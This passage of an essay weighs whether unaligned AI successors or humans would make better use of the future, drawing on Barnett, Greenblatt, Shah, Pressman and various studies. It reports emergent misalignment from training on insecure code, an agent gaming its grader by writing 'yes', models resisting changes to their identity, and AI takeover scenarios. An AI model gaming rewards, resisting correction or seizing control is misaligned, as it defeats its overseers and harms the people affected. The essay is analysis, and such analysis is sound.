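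Sparing people and creating good lives may also require different motives. An AI that respects whoever already exists has nothing more to do once they have what they want, so it may never create a new mind. One commenter expected that, after enough reflection, he would give no special consideration to the minds that happened to exist in 2022 and would care more about better ones that could exist instead. An AI with this outlook might kill everyone and then fill the galaxies with wonderful lives. Nearly everyone would choose the first AI over the second, except strict total utilitarians, who would choose the second.

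Another commenter asked why an AI that kept a trace of human kindness wouldn't also keep a trace of the human taste for power, or for watching enemies suffer. Christiano granted that an AI might care about humans in ways that humans would hate. He was disputing only the claim that it would be indifferent to them.

### What an AI learns from human text

In a 2024 essay, Barnett expects an unaligned AI's preferences to resemble those expressed in human writing, though not exactly, because aligned and unaligned AIs would probably go through much the same pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of mostly human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. Barnett concedes that an AI could learn human concepts without acquiring human preferences, but he sees little reason to expect a goal as perverse as making as many paperclips as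 possible.

An AI shaped by human influences won't necessarily have human goals, however. In his 2018 post, Christiano said it was as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe, maximising some strange version of profit, as to imagine AIs making strange art. A company may pursue something that few of its employees care about, even though they all have ordinary human values.

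The best evidence for Barnett's side concerns the concepts that AIs learn. John David Pressman's *Varieties of Doom* (2025) collects some of it. Above a certain size, different neural networks learn similar internal representations of the same things, and researchers can now translate between two models' representations without any matched examples. Pressman attributes this convergence to the models all learning from data about the same material universe. He thinks neural networks contradict Yudkowsky's earlier suggestion that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia.

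Pressman also cites work on adversarial examples, which are pictures with a faint pattern of noise that makes a network mistake, say, an apple for a dog. No person would make that mistake, so many people concluded that the network's idea of an apple was nothing like theirs. Researchers have since trained networks that resist such attacks much better, though not completely. To make one of these networks misread a handwritten digit, an attacker has to alter the digit until it looks like a different one. With one of the new methods, searching for the image that best fits a description produces a recognisable picture. This weakens the earlier objection to Grace's analogy with faces, that such a search finds only noise. One commenter thought the research showed something subtler than convergence, so it may not carry over to every kind of concept.

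A mind can share human concepts and use them for any purpose. A fraudster, for example, needs to understand well what honest people want. Pressman accepts this, and writes that models learn similar representations but diverge in the parts that serve their particular tasks. The range of possible goals is still vast, and it includes the paperclip maximiser's.

Pressman also restates Yudkowsky's argument in terms of an AI with two modern parts: a policy, such as a language model, that suggests plausible next steps, and a planner that searches many sequences of steps for the one that scores best on some goal. Any kindness the AI has is in the policy, which learned it from human text. The planner selects only for high scores, and the deeper it searches, the more it exploits accidental features of how the AI represents its goal. A deep enough search can therefore produce an unkind result even if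 the policy is kind. Pressman doubts that the first human-level AIs will go wrong this badly. But if he has described the mechanism correctly, a chatbot's kind behavior is weak evidence of how a system planning the use of a galaxy would behave.

### Measured preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility score to every outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were inconsistent, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also had preferences more similar to one another's, which Mazeika and colleagues attributed to overlapping training data.

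These preferences were mixed. Larger models mostly disliked outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. No impartialist could accept those trade-offs. Still, GPT-4o seems to care about people but weight them badly. In the earlier example with two goods, weighting the goods badly did much less damage than leaving one out.

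The way a model values larger quantities may matter more than its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of N units of something often followed the curve U = a ln N + b closely. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 100 is worth as much as going from a billion to ten billion. Suppose an AI values good lives in this way but values some other goal, such as computing digits of pi, in direct proportion to the resources it uses. It has R stars and spends X of them on good lives, so it maximises

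a ln X + k(R − X)

where k is the value it puts on a star's worth of digits. Setting the derivative to zero gives X = a/k, which does not depend on R. If the AI has one star and spends half of it on good lives, then with a thousand stars it will still spend half a star on them. Its directed share drops from 0.5 to 0.0005. If the AI's value for digits of pi is logarithmic too, its directed share stays at 0.5 however many stars it has. So two AIs that behave identically on Earth could have very different values of x_A, depending on which of their desires is hardest to satisfy. A curve that fits answers to a questionnaire can't settle how a model would feel about galaxies.

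A model also has nothing at stake when it states a preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models avoided long runs of tedious work, such as alphabetising, more than equally long runs of creative work. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all of them liked best the questions that invited the sort of thing they write when they can write anything. When Wang and colleagues let them write anything, their favourite subject was memory, and another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative".

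The models agreed closely about which kinds of question they preferred, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs. They agreed less about occupational tasks, though most liked technical work and disliked real estate. When they had free time and access to tools, they chose different activities. Some drew mathematical patterns, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences about questions, though this trend weakened when Wang and colleagues left out models that strongly tended to choose an option by its position, first or second.

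Wang and colleagues think that developers did not intend many of these preferences and had no commercial reason to want them. They couldn't test the models from before the later stages of training, so this is partly a guess. If they are right, training gives models desires that nobody planned, as Soares would expect. But plenty of people also dislike alphabetising and enjoy thinking about memory, so the unplanned desires look fairly human, as Barnett would expect. None of the choices they gave the models was between creating good lives and using the same resources for something else, which is the choice that determines x_A.

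Measured preferences may not motivate a model much, either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them and, according to Wang and colleagues, found no reliable effect. This is some reason to doubt that the models have those preferences, just as we would doubt that a person loved money if they worked no harder for it.

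Another problem with using any of these results to estimate x_A is that companies had already trained most of these models to be helpful and harmless, with some success. An unaligned AI that controls the future is by definition one for which this training failed, and if it took control by force, it is probably not a typical failure.

### How later training can change a model's values

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 how easily training can make a well-behaved model harmful. In their experiment, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises and builds on, they gave models further training on code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers used secure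 code, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as teaching material.

The teaching-material control suggests that the models learned not only a bad coding habit but also the character of someone who would secretly give a stranger faulty code. If so, a language model learns values from human text partly in groups that make up a character, and some of those characters are malicious. An AI that goes wrong in one respect may then go wrong in many others. This failure is more human than the paperclip maximiser's, but not necessarily better. A malicious AI might use resources to cause suffering on purpose, which x_A can't represent because it can't fall below zero.

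Values may also vary between training runs. An OpenAI employee who posts on X as roon wrote that repeating reinforcement learning on the same data with a new random seed produces a slightly different personality. Published experiments have measured related effects. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested models for cognitive biases after training them on the same instructions with three different seeds. Some biases stayed much the same, while others were almost absent with one seed and strong with another. Averaging over the seeds still showed a stable pattern.

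Reinforcement learning may drive models further apart. In the version called RLVR, a model practises problems whose answers a computer can check. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model's language drifted from where it started when the problems were of a new kind for it. Copies of one model trained on the same task with different seeds also became less legible to each other. The paper includes a proof that developers can't limit this drift without also limiting how much reward the model can expect to earn. Nobody has shown that a model's concern for others drifts as its language does. But AIs will probably need a lot of this training to go beyond what humans have written down.

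When a commenter put roon's remark to Pressman, he answered that reinforcement learning differs from pretraining because the model learns from its own output, creating a feedback loop that can get stuck in odd patterns. This is a fair defence of his claim about concepts, but it weakens the case for human-like goals. The evidence for convergence comes mostly from pretraining, and an AI's final goals may depend more on what comes afterwards.

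### Models that change themselves

An AI with billions of years ahead of it would presumably redesign itself many times. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) tested a small version of this by letting six language models write and rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model started with a blank prompt, tested each draft by talking to a copy of itself that was using it, and stopped when it saw no need for further changes or reached a limit. Stroganov ran the experiment 54 times, sometimes giving the models no goal and sometimes telling them to make themselves better or happier.

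Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, and were still present after 101 rewrites in one run with GPT-4o. Stroganov found no vocabulary of domination, manipulation or power-seeking in any of the 134 prompts the models wrote in the runs without a goal. But 8 of the 18 runs with an instruction to become happier ended with a prompt that no longer mentioned a user and dealt only with the model's own state.

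That is mild evidence that self-modification preserves values, but the models were changing very little. Their weights, the learned numbers that produce their behaviour, stayed the same, so the same underlying model produced every rewrite. Stroganov had a judge blindly compare answers from before and after 20 of GPT-4o's rewrites, and the judge had no reliable preference for any of them. An AI that could edit its weights or design a successor from scratch would have many more ways to lose its values.

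Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five open models to give different answers about what "I" refers to: the model's weights, a running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. They used 1,200 short dialogues for each answer, none of which expressed a wish or a value judgement. Each version then became more likely to reject a change that would end whatever it identified with. Rejections rose by 45 percentage points among versions that identified with their weights, 24 among those that identified with preferences and 8 among those that identified with a goal.

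Most of these versions were also more willing to be replaced by an identical copy. Untrained models approved of this 47% of the time, and versions that identified with something that could be copied approved 74% to 95% of the time. When Hao and Ho gave these versions control over a successor, the versions tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

So whether an AI stays kind may depend on what it considers itself to be. An AI that identifies with its preferences has a reason to protect them, whether they are good or bad. Mazeika and colleagues found some sign of this, since larger models gave lower scores to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. But the versions that identified with their model family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject changes to anything else, including their preferences. An AI like that might give up its kindness as long as its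 descendants spread.

### Pressman's estimate

Pressman has tried to use considerations like these to estimate the probability that AI successors would be worth having. He borrows his standard from Yudkowsky, who told Faggella in an interview that a valuable future contains "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". Pressman splits this standard into traits, partly following the list in Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, and guesses how likely successors are to have each one.

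| Trait | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 0.8 | Language models already behave as if they were self-aware, though planning programs probably feel nothing |
| Others to care about | 0.9 | Slow communication between stars would split even a single AI into separate minds |
| Care for those others | 0.99 | Minds that want fun would want to have it together |
| Boredom | 0.9 | A working agent needs something to stop it repeating itself |
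| No wireheading | 0.8 | Developers meet the problem early and can't build a general agent until they solve it |
| Active learning | 0.9 | The successful agents so far choose what to learn next |

Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Pressman saw an early form of this in an agent he was training. It learned to fill its output with the word "yes" because this made the language model grading its work output "yes" too. He hopes to train agents on tasks where cheating at one step makes the whole plan fail, so that they learn to avoid easy rewards, much as most people have learned to fear heroin without trying it.

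Multiplying the six numbers gives

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.46

Pressman lowers this to one third because his list doesn't cover everything that matters. He also gives successors a 50% chance of feeling that they choose freely, but leaves this out of the product because he doesn't think a good future requires it. Including it would halve the product to 0.23.

Pressman then multiplies the chances that each trait is missing, which gives about 4 × 10⁻⁷, and offers this as the probability of the classic paperclip future. He admits that this seems a little extreme, since he had previously said only that the chance was below 1%. But as a commenter pointed out, 4 × 10⁻⁷ is the chance that all six traits are missing at once, and if value is fragile, losing one may be enough. If every trait is essential, Pressman's own numbers put the chance of ruin at 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, which is more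 than a million times higher.

Most of the difference between the two figures comes from futures that lack exactly one trait. These have a probability of 0.39, compared with 0.15 for futures that lack two or more. An impartialist therefore has to decide how bad each single loss would be. There is a 0.12 probability that the AIs lack only consciousness, and for a hedonist these futures are worthless. There is another 0.12 probability that wireheading is the only fault. A hedonist might think these futures very good if the reward signal feels good and the AI makes many copies of itself, but the AI might instead use the galaxy's resources to protect a single reward counter. The probability that the AIs lack only boredom is 0.05, and a hedonist might not count that as a loss.

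As another commenter pointed out, multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the traits are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of having all six traits can be anywhere from 0.29 (1 minus the sum of the six chances of failure, 0.71) to 0.8 (the smallest of the six probabilities). The chance that all six are missing can be as high as 0.01, the chance that care is missing. Pressman's older figure of less than 1% therefore fits his numbers much better than 4 × 10⁻⁷ does. If values come in bundles, as the insecure-code experiment suggests, having all six traits and having none are both more likely than his multiplication implies.

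The 0.99 for care is the hardest number to defend. Pressman says that whether AIs would care about each other probably comes down to whether they want to have fun, so the figure makes most sense as the probability of care if they do. Even then, wanting companions to have fun with doesn't imply caring about those who can't join in. AIs could be devoted to one another and still treat the minds that run their factories as machinery. Christiano and Soares were arguing about whether an AI would be kind to creatures that are of no use to it, which Pressman's list doesn't cover.

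Yudkowsky's list includes enjoyable experiences, but the estimate has no factor for enjoyment. Successors could be conscious, curious and sociable but still miserable. The estimate also doesn't account for whether these traits would last. One commenter accepted it for the beginning of an AI takeover but thought that a superintelligence that didn't value its own consciousness would later get rid of it. One further requirement with a 72% chance of being met would lower the estimate from 0.46 to about one third, as would two with an 85% chance each. Requiring enjoyment, permanence and kindness to the weak would probably lower it below one third.

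Another commenter pointed out that a paperclip maximiser could have all six traits. It could be a community of conscious AIs who cooperate, keep learning, never get stuck in a loop and refuse to fake their paperclip count. Pressman's list doesn't cover how the successors use their resources, which is what x_A depends on. Suppose there is a one in three chance that an unaligned AI has the right traits, and that it otherwise directs 0.001 of its resources to value. To match the human share of 0.05 on average, an AI with the right traits would have to direct about 0.15, three times as much as humans do. When comparing the risks of building AI with those of waiting, Pressman guesses that successors close to humans in temperament would achieve 70% of what humans would. If that means a share of 0.035 for AIs with the right traits, human control is still worth about four times as much as unaligned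 AI, compared with 25 times in the first case.

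## Whether humans in control would do much better

The examples so far have mostly used an illustrative directed share of 5% for humans. Soares is far more optimistic. His 2022 essay treats a strong utopia as practically certain if humans could aim a superintelligence at what they ideally want. Barnett thinks people would aim it at what they already want, mostly a comfortable life for themselves and their families. If he is right, x_H could be so low that an unaligned AI might easily match it.

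### What people would do with aligned AI

Barnett's case in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* builds on an earlier post, in which he separated alignment from moral achievement. If AIs reliably did what their users wanted, people would become enormously richer, and Barnett predicts that they would spend the new wealth much as they spend their money today. He cites official figures showing that the median American household put 3.1% of its spending into gifts and charity in 2019. He also points out that many people who eat meat admit privately that they don't like causing animals to suffer, but few give it up. He expects people who settle other stars to want a return on their investment.

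Some readers of that post were even more pessimistic. One imagined a library containing the solution to every alignment problem, and expected visitors to ignore the books on doing good and take the one on becoming a quadrillionaire. Another thought that power-seeking companies and governments would shape the future more than ordinary consumers would, and that these institutions wouldn't have altruistic goals either.

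In the later essay, Barnett asks what this means for total utilitarians, who have no special attachment to human preferences. To them, giving an AI those preferences is good only if it leads to more minds with good lives. Alignment could help if aligned AIs were more likely to be conscious, but he sees no reason to expect that. It could also help if aligned AIs were more likely to want to create happy minds. Some humans are total utilitarians, and AIs that shared the full range of human preferences would presumably include some that wanted what they want.

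Barnett finds this second argument more plausible but still weak, because total utilitarians are rare. Apart from wanting children, which is becoming less common, people seldom say they want to add conscious beings to the universe. When they do create such beings, they usually intend to use them, as farmers do with animals.

Some widespread values work against filling the world with happy minds. Most people want to preserve wilderness, though data centres on the same land might run immense numbers of conscious AIs. Birth rates are falling in much of the world, but Barnett knows of no country that has considered the drastic measures a strict total utilitarian might recommend, such as forcing people to have children or letting parents sell their children's labour. An unaligned AI might not share these values. It would probably have learned human moral concepts from its training data, and Barnett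 thinks it could end up caring more about total welfare than people do. He concludes that alignment could be good or bad from a total utilitarian view, and that its value is plausibly about neutral.

The conservation example is weaker than it looks, because Earth is a negligible part of what is at stake. To make much difference, people would have to leave most of the galaxies alone too. If untouched space contains no value, then in the first case, where humans direct 5% and the AI 0.1%, humans could leave 90% of their stars untouched and still create about 2.5 times as much value as the AI. They would have to leave about 96% untouched for the two futures to be equally valuable. Some people may want that, but love of national parks is not much evidence that most people would.

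### Three moral views

Barnett does support alignment work, for reasons that have little to do with the far future. He compares three moral views and gives his best guess about what each implies.

| Moral view | What matters most | Value of alignment | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism with a focus on the far future | Filling the cosmos with happy beings | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear; plausibly neutral if the delay is for the sake of alignment |
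| Human species preservationism | The survival of the human species | Clearly positive in almost any scenario | Clearly positive if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species |
| Concern for people alive now or soon | Improving those people's lives | Clearly positive in almost any scenario | Probably negative if the chance of extinction or something similarly bad is below one in three |

He finds the first and third views the most compelling and rejects the second as speciesist. So he wants AI aligned mainly because it would benefit people who already exist. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says that privileging human values over AI values is largely arbitrary from an impartial standpoint. He would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who didn't share all his values.

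The table has no row for an impartialist who cares about the far future but isn't sure that total utilitarianism is right. Greenblatt is closer to that position. He says he ultimately cares about whatever he would endorse after careful reflection, not about a simplified version of total utilitarianism. If other people who reflect tend to reach conclusions similar to his, that gives him, but not Barnett's total utilitarian, a reason to prefer human control.

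### A minority that tries to do good

Greenblatt's main objection is that Barnett looks at how most resources would be used, when nearly all the value could come from the small share spent deliberately on creating it. If b is tiny, the value of the future depends almost entirely on the 5% of human spending that isn't selfish.

He also doubts that today's household budgets are a good guide. Over millions of years people could live far longer, become much smarter or take advice from minds that are, and think hard about what they want. Greenblatt expects human preferences to change far more in the next ten million years than in the last two thousand. A reader of Barnett's earlier post similarly argued that once everyone was vastly richer, people's selfish desires would be fairly easy to satisfy, so most resources would go to moral aims. Barnett answered that people are already much richer than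 their ancestors but don't obviously give away a larger fraction of their income.

That's a fair point about the past, but this increase in wealth would be far larger. If ten billion people divided Bostrom's 6 × 10¹⁸ reachable stars equally, each would own 600 million of them. Nobody has ever had to decide what to do with so much, so the share of income that an American family gives away after paying for housing and a car is weak evidence of what people would choose.

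The very rich are probably a better guide. Greenblatt observes that they devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism, and he expects this to increase. He also thinks, with some uncertainty, that people who want to do as much good as possible at any scale already hold a non-trivial share of the world's wealth and have even more influence among those who build AI. But pledged money may never be given, and most philanthropy has a limited aim. A foundation set up to eradicate malaria has nothing left to fund once malaria is gone. Only donors who want ever more good lives would have a use for a galaxy's resources, so the altruistic share of today's wealth probably overstates x_H.

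Trade could push x_H the other way. Greenblatt imagines that people who want to do good on a large scale control 10% of resources, while everyone else competes for status. The status seekers might mostly want things that are scarce but need little computation, such as land on Earth or the best-looking stars. They would bid up the prices of these things to absurd levels and sell their dull, distant galaxies cheaply to anyone who wanted to run minds there.

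A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let a be the altruists' share of all wealth, and suppose they spend all of it on bulk resources, meaning the ordinary stars that make up nearly everything. Everyone else spends a fraction f of their wealth on bulk resources and the rest on rarities. If all buyers pay the same price, each group gets bulk resources in proportion to what it spends:

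x_H = a / (a + f(1 − a))

| Altruists' share of wealth (a) | Others spend everything on bulk (f = 1) | Others spend a tenth (f = 0.1) | Others spend a hundredth (f = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With f at 0.1, altruists who own 1% of the wealth end up with 9% of the stars, even though the owners of the rest don't care. That is more than the 5% in the first case. Greenblatt admits that fashion could raise or lower f. If owning more galaxies than one's neighbour were the greatest mark of status, f would be close to 1 and trade would add almost nothing. Investors who wanted galaxies in order to acquire more galaxies would also raise f.

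Trade could help altruistic AIs too, if unaligned AIs had a mixture of goals and respected each other's property, but how much it helped would depend on what the other AIs wanted. A paperclip maximiser wants bulk resources for itself and won't sell them cheaply, so in an economy of paperclip makers f is about 1. The same share of altruists would therefore achieve less among such AIs than among people who mostly want a house with a good view. Humans would lose this advantage if the AIs' selfish desires were as easy to satisfy as ours.

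### Where Barnett and Greenblatt part ways

Barnett wasn't persuaded that altruism matters so much more than self-interest, since selfish people's happiness also adds to total welfare. Greenblatt replied that ten billion selfish humans would be a radically inefficient way to use a universe to produce welfare. If digital minds used as much power as human brains, the 600 million stars each person would own could run about 10³⁴ of them. The owner would have to become an extraordinary kind of being to experience even a trivial fraction of those minds' welfare alone.

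Barnett pointed out that this could count against alignment. If alignment makes a small human population very rich, a total utilitarian might prefer a much larger population of unaligned AIs who each have less. Greenblatt thought that the welfare in both cases would be negligible beside what people or AIs would create on purpose, and he wasn't convinced that there would be more AIs. Greenblatt soon stopped replying, and Barnett complained that he still hadn't seen a concise argument with its assumptions stated.

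By then they agreed on more than it seemed. Both thought that what someone does for their own happiness could count, and neither thought that most people are utilitarians. They disagreed about whether human spending would change much after long reflection, and about whether unaligned AIs would be at least as likely as humans to want good lives to exist. *What's the argument for why an AI future will create lots of value* takes Greenblatt's side on the second question. It predicts that most happiness will come from those who value happiness at least somewhat and want more of it at any scale, and guesses that humans are more likely than AIs to have such values. It adds that AIs are even less likely to value things like knowledge or friendship for their own sake, since those values seem more specific to humans.

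This doesn't require anyone to be a pure utilitarian. One participant in a related discussion imagined an agent with mixed aims that gave about half of the universe to happy minds, most of the rest to some other large-scale goal, and a few planets to ordinary human concerns. By a utilitarian's standards, that universe is about half as good as the best one. So x_H isn't necessarily small just because committed utilitarians are rare. Millions of people with a moderate wish to see others flourish could have the same effect, provided the wish doesn't fade once their own part of the galaxy is pleasant.

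Rohin Shah, who also replied to Barnett's essay, offered a toy model in which human control does better even if almost nobody has the right values. He supposes that someone using human moral concepts could hold any of a million values, including utilitarianism. Humanity holds a thousand of these, utilitarianism among them, and gives each equal weight, so an AI aligned with humanity gives utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000.

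An unaligned AI instead holds S values drawn at random from the same million. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, its weight is 1/S. The expected weight is

(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

The number S cancels out, so it doesn't matter whether the AI has one value or thousands. Utilitarianism gets a thousand times more weight under human control only because we know that some humans hold it and don't know that the AI does.

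Barnett thought the model made utilitarianism look much more fragile than it is. "Create lots of good experiences" is a simple idea, and minds that have experiences might often arrive at it. He compared utilitarianism to building pyramids. Humans aren't very interested in pyramids, so our level of interest is probably not unusual, and aliens or AIs might well build as many as we do. People aren't very utilitarian either, so he saw little reason to expect AIs to be less so.

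Shah replied that this depends on why some humans are utilitarians. He suspected that feeling pleasure and pain and having empathy had a lot to do with it, and that an AI might lack these. Barnett expects unaligned AIs to be conscious, and so to have some of the same motives. Shah also acknowledged that the toy model didn't reflect his real views, because he was unsure how much of an accident utilitarianism was in humans.

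### How small the human share can be

We can put Shah's weights into the earlier formula, V = x + (1 − x)b, treating them as directed shares.

| Case | x_H | x_A | b | V_H | V_A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-products almost worthless | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 | 0.000002 | 500 |
| By-products worth more | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001999 | 0.001001 | 2 |
| Equal directed shares | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001999 | 0.001999 | 1 |

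Humans waste 99.9% of their resources in every row, but in the top row they still create about 500 times as much value as the AI. Their advantage there is worth about 6 × 10¹⁵ well-used stars, which an impartialist can't dismiss. In the next row the absolute gap is nearly the same, but by-products make up so much of the value in both futures that human control is only twice as good. If the directed shares are equal, there is no gap, whatever their size. Barnett's claim that alignment is neutral therefore requires AIs to be about as altruistic as people are, on average, but it doesn't require people to be selfish.

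But human selfishness makes that condition much easier to meet. If x_H is 0.001, a one in a thousand chance that an unaligned AI would devote everything to good lives is enough to match it in expectation, even if all other unaligned AIs are worthless. To prefer human control, someone who thinks humans are this wasteful needs to be more than 99.9% confident that AI successors wouldn't do this, and it is hard to see how anyone could be. If trade or reflection raises x_H to 0.5, the required chance rises to 50%. So the impartial case for alignment depends heavily on optimism about humans, which pessimists about AI don't always defend.

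Someone can prefer human control and still think that AI control would be worth a good deal. In another online discussion, a person who argued for keeping control guessed that AIs that had seized power would achieve 10% to 30% of what humans would, and that aliens would achieve 50% to 90%. On those figures, human control is about three to ten times as good as an AI takeover. That advantage is much smaller than in the first case, but a takeover would still lose most of the value.

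### Which humans are in control

The argument from trade assumes that many people own a share of the future. Aligned AI could instead let one person or a small group take over, and x_H would then depend on their choices. If 10% of people are altruists, a ruler picked at random has a 10% chance of being one, so the expected directed share would be at most about 0.1, assuming nobody else used the stars well. With shared ownership and f at 0.1, the same population reached 0.53. On these assumptions, a total utilitarian should want power spread widely, even among people who mostly disagree with them.

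Dictators are not a random sample of people, though. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a rough research note for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson compares a person who seizes the world with an AI that does. Evolution often rewarded people's ancestors for behaving badly, and everyday life still rewards it, whereas developers can choose an AI's training data and watch what it does. But a takeover should lower our opinion of whoever carried it out. If an AI did, that would suggest that alignment failed completely. Davidson thinks this would mostly show that developers failed to teach it rules such as not lying, and would also be some evidence that they failed to give it good values. He thinks we should also expect a human who took over to be much worse than if we knew nothing about how they came to power.

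He concedes that an AI might have very alien values and do nothing worthwhile with its power, which is less likely for a human. This concession may matter most to an impartialist. Even a vain and cruel ruler probably wants some people to be happy, though perhaps only friends and admirers. But a ruler who cared about a few million admirers and used the rest of the universe for monuments would have a directed share close to zero, and a cruel one might create suffering on purpose. So futures with humans in control can differ from one another as much as human and AI control do in the earlier tables.

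### Digital minds under human control

Humans could also do harm with the resources they don't spend on themselves or on others' welfare. Barnett worries that the ability to suffer might make AIs more productive or cheaper to train. People would then have to choose between their own standard of living and the welfare of the AIs that support it. Judging by the meat industry, they might choose their standard of living.

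In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that the process of alignment could itself be a form of mistreatment. They imagine that in 2080 a company uses scans of thousands of volunteers to build Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. The company tries to make her safe and useful with methods much like those that researchers use or propose for AI today, and Bradley and Saad find ten ways in which it wrongs her.

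| Wrong | What the company does to Emma |
|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, although it can foresee the harm to her |
| Destruction | Deletes many copies of her along the way |
| Suffering | Uses stress and fear to discourage unwanted thoughts |
| Deception | Makes her believe that she has escaped, to see what she does |
| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs that conflict with its goals |
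| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts, usually without her knowledge |
| Exploitation | Sells her labour and pays her nothing |
| Confinement | Keeps her in its facilities and in virtual worlds |
| Stunting | Limits her abilities, including her ability to improve herself |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, property or right to make contracts |

They add that a mind unlike ours might suffer harms we can't imagine, so a developer that avoided all ten wrongs might still be committing others. Emma is an extreme example, and they don't offer her story as a forecast. But they think the argument also applies to advanced successors of today's language models, and that even a 1% chance that such a system has interests like a person's would require a justification.

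The obvious fixes tend to have problems. Emma can't give informed consent to a process that depends on deceiving her, and the company would have to begin that process before she could consent to anything. Paying her wouldn't make her free to refuse the work. Giving her large amounts of pleasure in return might leave her better off overall, but Bradley and Saad deny that this would erase the wrong, just as helping a colleague get a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her. Benefits to later copies also can't make up for what happened to the copies the company deleted.

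A strict total utilitarian rejects those last two objections, because on that view a large enough benefit to anyone can outweigh a harm to someone else. The alignment process is also tiny on a cosmic scale. The company tests copies of Emma for about ten billion subjective years before releasing her fully. At 20 watts per mind, a star like the Sun could power that much experience in less than a millionth of a second. If alignment even slightly improved how people used the stars, the gain in total welfare would far outweigh any harm to the copies. Many readers will take this as another reason to distrust the total view, since it would excuse almost any cruelty to the first digital minds.

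Bradley and Saad's practical objection is harder for a utilitarian to avoid. Farmers could give animals good lives before killing them, but many shoppers prefer cheaper meat, and the same market pressure would apply to AI labour. Emma's makers plan to sell her in enormous numbers, including to armies and totalitarian governments. If people got used to treating digital minds this way and carried the habit to other stars, the harm would no longer be small, and it would lower b_H, the by-product value under human control.

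How far b_H would have to fall depends on x_H. Suppose by-products are worth nothing under AI control. In the first case, where humans direct 5% of their resources and the AI 0.1%, b_H would have to fall to about −0.052 to make the two futures equal. That could happen if people used half of their undirected resources to run working minds, and each unit spent this way did about a tenth as much harm as a well-spent unit does good. Such a civilisation would be horrifying, and it would devote a much larger share of its resources to running workers than most industry would require. But with the shares from Shah's model, a b_H of −0.001 is enough. So mass mistreatment is most likely to reverse the comparison if Barnett is also right that few people would try to do good.

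There is some evidence about how much people will care. Bradley and Saad cite a survey, published in 2024, in which younger people were more concerned about the suffering of language models and more likely to expect sentient AI within a century. They also note that Anthropic has hired someone to work on AI welfare. Specialists are fairly open to the idea of conscious machines. In a 2020 survey, about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it. In another survey, 67% of consciousness scientists thought that machines could be conscious. Still, the concern people express in surveys may do little to change what they buy, just as some people eat meat despite their qualms.

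### What alignment leaves undone

None of this shows that an unaligned AI would treat digital minds better. It would have the same incentives, and nobody could pass a law to restrain it. Bradley and Saad don't recommend building unaligned systems. They say ethical alignment may be possible, and want developers to hold off on creating AIs that merit moral consideration until someone has worked out how to align them ethically.

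For an impartialist, evidence that humans would behave badly lowers the value of keeping them in control as they are. It also raises the value of improving how they would behave. Let p be the probability that humans keep control, and ignore by-products. The expected value of the future is

p·x_H + (1 − p)·x_A

Suppose p is 0.5 and the directed shares are those of the first case, 0.05 for humans and 0.001 for AI. The expected value is then 0.0255. Raising p to 0.6 adds 0.0049, while doubling x_H to 0.1 adds 0.025. Doing both adds 0.0349, more than the two separate gains combined, because better human values help only if humans are in control, which a higher p makes more likely. These figures don't account for how hard each change would be, and doubling humanity's directed share may be far harder than making AI a little safer.

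MacAskill argues that this second kind of work deserves much more attention, because a civilisation can avoid both extinction and a misaligned takeover and still fall far short of what it could achieve. Bradley and Saad suggest some concrete steps: bans on particular designs, legal protection for AIs that merit moral consideration, more research on which systems those are, and a tax on mistreatment. The tax would be calculated by multiplying how strongly a system shows signs of having interests by how badly its owner would be treating it if it did. A company could lower its bill by building a system with fewer such signs or by treating it better.

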